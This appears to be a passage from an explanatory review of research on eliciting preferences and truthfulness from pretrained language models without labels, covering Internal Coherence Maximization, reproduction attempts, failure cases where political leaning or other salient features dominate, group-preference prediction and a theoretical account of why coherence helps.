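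The team then used a version of the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers with the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet, and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained one assistant with this reward model and another with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. The two assistants scored equally well on average, though the first scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another reward model, so they don't directly measure whether users would have been equally satisfied.

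Human labels still worked better when there were enough of them. In a direct test of the Claude 4 Sonnet reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels for the same number of pairs. A model trained on only 512 human labels was less accurate than the ICM-trained one.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because pretrained models don't associate a poem's quality with the sun. A few labels from this reader might have revealed her taste, which ICM could not find through internal consistency alone.

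### Attempts to reproduce it

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) investigated which parts of ICM mattered. Including many correctly labelled examples in a pretrained model's prompt improved its performance, and examples with random labels produced 53 to 93 per cent of that improvement. On the preference task, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of using correct labels.

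A model can't learn what people prefer from random labels. The examples must mostly have shown it what kind of answer to give, and it already had a usable representation of helpfulness. This supports Wentworth's idea that pointing to a concept can take little information. But it also makes the preference task a weak test of ICM, because almost any hint was enough.

Shrivastava and colleagues fed the model's predictions back to it as examples for the next round and removed contradictions. They found that these two steps together achieved between 83 and 100 per cent of the improvement from correct labels.

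They had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on the preference task, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the code had labelled all 256 examples. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that their settings were right, and other researchers told them of similar problems. Only someone with correct labels could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop the search there.

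Another weakness of the truthfulness result is that the consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to share a label. If one answer to a question was obviously false, the rule could force the correct labels onto other answers the model was unsure about. Shrivastava and colleagues describe this as leakage that can inflate accuracy. The leakage doesn't affect the preference task, where the rule only prevents two answers from each being labelled better than the other.

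They also increased the training sets for mathematics and preferences from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Models trained on correct labels improved by around 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less, and some fell to near chance. They didn't test ICM at this scale. They suggest that larger training runs with correct labels teach the model something new, whereas unsupervised methods mostly bring out what it has already learned.

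### When another concept stands out more

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another concept is more prominent than the wanted one. They used CCS and several related methods, including the one that feeds predictions back as examples, but not ICM itself.

One test used the methods to label statements by politicians and commentators as factually correct or incorrect. Each statement also had a political leaning unrelated to its accuracy. The labels mostly followed political leaning when the prompt was about leaning, and for nearly all the methods they still followed leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt was about factual correctness.

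The same problem occurred with mathematics. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. A method can therefore do well on a standard test and fail when a more prominent feature appears, and without labels its users might not notice.

A search for coherent labels on the viewer's evenings could find "healthy habits" instead of "what she wanted", because much of what people write about late nights on the phone is disapproving. The labels would agree with one another and with magazine advice, but they would be wrong about every late evening she was glad of.

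Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. An ideal method would answer the mathematics problems confidently and give the political claims intermediate scores, since those claims have no agreed right answer. But every method without labels from the same tasks was about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. A method for learning preferences should likewise give an uncertain answer when nothing it has learned settles what someone wants. The tests used models from 2024 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and newer models may do better.

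### Predicting what groups prefer

People disagree about values, so researchers have to specify whose preferences a model should describe. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to label survey questions separately for different groups, such as people of one country or supporters of one American party. They then used these labels as examples when asking a model for each group's most common answers to other questions.

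With ICM's labels as examples, a Llama model chose the most common answer 71.7 per cent of the time for countries and 81.9 per cent for political groups. With the real survey answers, the figures were 71.2 and 81.0 per cent. When Mahbub and colleagues changed some of the labels to make the set less coherent but equally accurate, accuracy on new questions fell by about eight points. A coherent set of labels seems to help the model represent a type of person, even if some of the labels are wrong.

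The results were uneven. For Nigeria and Russia, ICM's examples did not significantly improve predictions over naming the country alone, and for Brazil they made predictions worse. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method works worst for groups that are poorly represented in the training text.

For each of the three countries where ICM had done worst, they then ran it on four different splits of the questions, and in each split they supplied the true answer to the question the model was least certain about. Those four labels raised accuracy for Nigeria by more than 30 points, to 70 per cent. With labels for four randomly chosen questions instead, it reached only 42 per cent. The size of the gain is uncertain because they tested only three countries with one fixed random seed, but this is a clear example of a few labels correcting what a model had learned without them.

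Mahbub and colleagues say that the text itself is only a proxy for what people want, and the same is true of survey answers. A model that correctly predicts a country's most common answer may also be wrong about almost half the people in it.

### Where the supervision comes from

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work. The search for coherent labels uses no supervision, but they argue that the supervision is already in the pretrained model, so they call the whole process, including pretraining, semi-supervised.

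Their theory is a version of Occam's razor in which an explanation counts as simple if the pretrained model finds it probable. A learner should choose the answers that fit its labelled examples best after subtracting a penalty,

√((−2 log₂ P + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

Here P is the probability the model gives to the complete set of answers, N is the number of labelled examples, and δ is the chance of failure that the learner accepts. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 15 percentage points if P is 2^(−20) and about 32 if P is 2^(−100). A model that gives the right answers a higher probability therefore needs fewer labels. With no labels, the penalty is infinite, so there is no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when coherence alone is enough.

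This also explains why language models are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A pretrained model is somewhat like the programming language they imagine, in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Millions of writers, rather than a designer, supplied the model's information about what is sensible by describing their wants and mistakes in words that they and their readers understood the same way.

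These results don't contradict the theorem, because the systems don't start from behaviour alone. The results do weaken a more practical claim, that developers must collect new preference labels for everything they want a system to respect. For concepts that people discuss often and mostly agree on, such as helpfulness, an instruction in words and a coherent set of examples can replace many of the labels. Someone still has to choose the words, and Wen and colleagues say people are needed to check that the model interprets them as intended.

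An individual's preferences are harder to learn. If most people who write about evenings like the viewer's regret them, a model that has no other information about her should predict that she regrets hers too. If she is an exception, a more coherent set of labels won't reveal it, but she could tell the model so in one sentence.
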